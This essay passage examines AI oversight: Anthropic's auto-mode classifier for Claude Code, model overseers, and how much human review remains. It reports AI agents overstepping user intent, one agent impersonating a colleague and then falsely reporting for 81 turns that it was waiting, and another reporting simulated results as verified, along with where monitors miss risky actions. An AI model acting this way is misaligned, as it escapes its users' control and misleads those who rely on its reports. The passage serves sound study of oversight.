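1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder.
2. For other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the same material again and may allow the action after all.
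4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, where the agent went further than its user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
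|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the needless interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

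The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A user who clicks through prompts as the testers did adds almost nothing to the classifier.

These are the developer's own figures, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But a model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do different work.

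Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

### Which of Ackerman's shortfalls have narrowed?

Models have most narrowed the shortfall in *nuance*. A P3P user would have needed thousands of settings to specify who may have which information. Auto mode's classifier can apply a general rule to a case that nobody listed. For example, it can allow an agent to upload code to the team's private store and block the same upload to a public one.

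A model can only weigh the context it receives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. It proposes the standard command, "make clean && make", whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project the command deletes only the temporary files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen, however well it understands language.

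Their solution runs each command in a sealed environment, records what it changes, and gives the approving model a short report. If the model blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state. They tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool did something harmful. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe tool, and the new method wrongly blocked 1.0% of these. Reviewers that relied on the text tended to block both versions.

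The benefits office could similarly run each day's suspensions in a copy of its payment system and show the reviewing model whose rent would go unpaid. This works only for effects that the office can hold back, because restoring the copy wouldn't recall a letter that had already been sent.

The gap in *social flexibility* has narrowed less. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This is only one run, but a new employee would be very unlikely to do the same.

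Reviewing models can misread roles too. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at the moment of delegation. This works because engineers foresaw the change of role, whereas a caseworker can help with a colleague's file without anyone having foreseen it.

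*Ambiguity* remains the hardest problem. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

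An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found much worse results. They gave the agent deliberately ambiguous requests in 128 scenarios, such as cancelling a job or clearing out old code branches. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it.

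A model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. People who only clicked "approve" might not have done better, since Anthropic's testers let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands. But a colleague who hears "clear out the old branches" can ask whether that includes the shared ones, while the classifier can only allow or block an action and leave it to the agent to ask.

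Ackerman was also interested in ambiguity that people want to keep. For example, a caseworker might say only that a decision "looks a bit odd". An AI reviewer that must return a verdict on every action can't preserve that ambiguity, even if it interprets the remark correctly.

### Longer explanations, more suspicion

Organisations also use models to check another model's finished work, which often comes with that model's explanation of how it did the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations, which they call *procedural traces*, affect five models acting as overseers. Unlike a log, a procedural trace contains only what the first model claims to have done.

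In one of their 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. An assistant recommends either a suitable restaurant or one that is too expensive. The overseer accepts or rejects the recommendation after reading it and a set of customer reviews, one of which complains about an $80 meal for two.

An overseer's *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations it rejects, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct ones it rejects. Both depend on its *decision criterion*, which is how suspicious it has to be before it rejects a recommendation.

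Suppose an overseer gives ten recommendations a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The five correct ones get 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the five wrong ones get 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. If it rejects everything above 4, it catches all five wrong recommendations (a 100% hit rate) and rejects two of the five correct ones (a 40% false-alarm rate). If it rejects everything above 2.5, the hit rate stays at 100%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 60%. The lower threshold makes the overseer more likely to reject recommendations, but no worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones, because the scores haven't changed.

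Similarly, the hit rate in the experiment was 99.3% with no procedural trace and 100% with the most elaborate trace, which falsely claimed that the assistant had double-checked the condition it had broken. The overseers named the right fault in 98% of their hits, so they weren't just rejecting everything. But the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%.

About 60% of the false alarms occurred because the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, this reason disappeared, but false alarms still rose with longer traces in three of the five models:

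| False-alarm rate | No trace, unlabelled | Most elaborate trace, unlabelled | No trace, labelled | Most elaborate trace, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Two Claude models changed much less. The other three models often raised the remaining false alarms because they treated a condition as broken when no review had confirmed that it was met. An explanation that lists more checks may give an overseer more claims to flag as unproven.

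The review that exposed the mistake was always on the screen, so the study can't show whether a model would notice a mistake when the evidence is missing or hard to find. The researchers also didn't give the same tasks to people.

False alarms matter because someone has to deal with them. Suppose a model with a 99% hit rate screens the office's 300 daily suspensions, and caseworkers spend 15 minutes reviewing each one it flags. Reviewing all 300 would take them 75 hours.

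| False-alarm rate | Mistaken suspensions flagged (of 60) | Correct suspensions flagged (of 240) | Caseworkers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 12 | 18 hours |
| 39% | 59 | 94 | 38 hours |
| 60% | 59 | 144 | 51 hours |

Even the most suspicious model would save the office a lot of work. But attaching a long explanation to each suspension to make the system more transparent might take 13 more hours of caseworkers' time a day.

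### How much review is left for people

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review an agent needs before its work reaches a set level of reliability. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each system, they looked for a rule that would reach that level while sending as few answers as possible to a clinician, then tested the rule on new cases.

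Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, despite being slightly more accurate. Newer models may need fewer reviews. However, 76% is a modest target, since nearly one audit in four would still be wrong.

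Using a model as an overseer depends on being able to pick out its wrong answers. Sending people the answers it is least sure about would have failed with Qwen3-Next-80B in the restaurant study, because its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to see what a reviewer could have found. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

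The study estimates that an independent model could have caught 74% of the failures by reading the unused evidence, and that human review could have caught 33%. Nobody reran the tasks to test these estimates. They are also somewhat suspect because they came from Claude, which is itself an AI model.

Catching a mistake would not have been enough either. In 34 of the runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next step but kept the underlying false belief. A reviewer that can only block actions would leave that belief in place.

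### A true substitute, or the same blind spots twice?

Some developers think a model can already replace people in much routine oversight. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that, for the main risks the company worries about, auto mode's risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". The experiment with 1,053 testers supports her on clearly dangerous commands. It compares the classifier with what people actually do, which is the right comparison for the removal test.

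The main objection is that a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose a classifier misses 17 of 100 dangerous actions. A second classifier with the same miss rate would miss about three of those 17 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but all 17 if it missed the same actions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a verifier with the same information as the worker adds little.

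This objection is weaker as an argument for keeping people. In Anthropic's experiment, testers also approved 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. People who are tired or in a hurry can share some of the classifier's blind spots. The objection is stronger when the alternative is someone with time and different information, such as a caseworker who can ring the employer.

Developers can make a reviewer more independent by choosing what it reads. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway its verdict. Anthropic found that the classifier performed worse when it received both the explanations and the results of the agent's tools. But those results can contain evidence that exposes a mistake. The report of effects that Wu and colleagues used seems a better compromise, because tracing software writes it instead of the agent.

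Other monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Monitors that rely on this reasoning may therefore become less useful as models change, but a record of what the agent did would still be available.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its caseworkers with a model that reviews all 300 suspensions and lifts the mistaken ones. The model would meet the need for *attention* better than a caseworker with 96 seconds per file. It might also improve *coordination*, because it could detect that ten claimants work for the same employer without anyone overhearing a phone call. It would also have the *power to intervene* before the rent was due.

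The model's *judgement in context* would depend on the *record*, because it could consider the call about the late payroll only if somebody had put that call on file. A model that misreads a new type of payslip will probably misread it in every file that day, whereas ten caseworkers would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

Neither side's evidence helps much with *giving an account*. The model could write the claimant a clear letter and answer her questions about it. But a tribunal might ask why the office chose this model, what it knew about the model's errors, and why it kept using the model after the first complaints. Those decisions were made by the office, not the model. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* adds that people often trust an AI system because they trust someone who trusts it. In an office with no caseworkers, a claimant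 would have fewer such people to turn to.

*Responsibility with redress* also stays with the office, partly because the office has to choose the decision criterion. Chen and colleagues calculate that the stricter reviewing that came with a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. In the benefits office, a false alarm takes fifteen minutes of a caseworker's time, and a missed error leaves a claimant without her rent. A model can apply any weighting of the two, but the office has to set it and defend it to the claimants whose mistaken suspensions the model misses.
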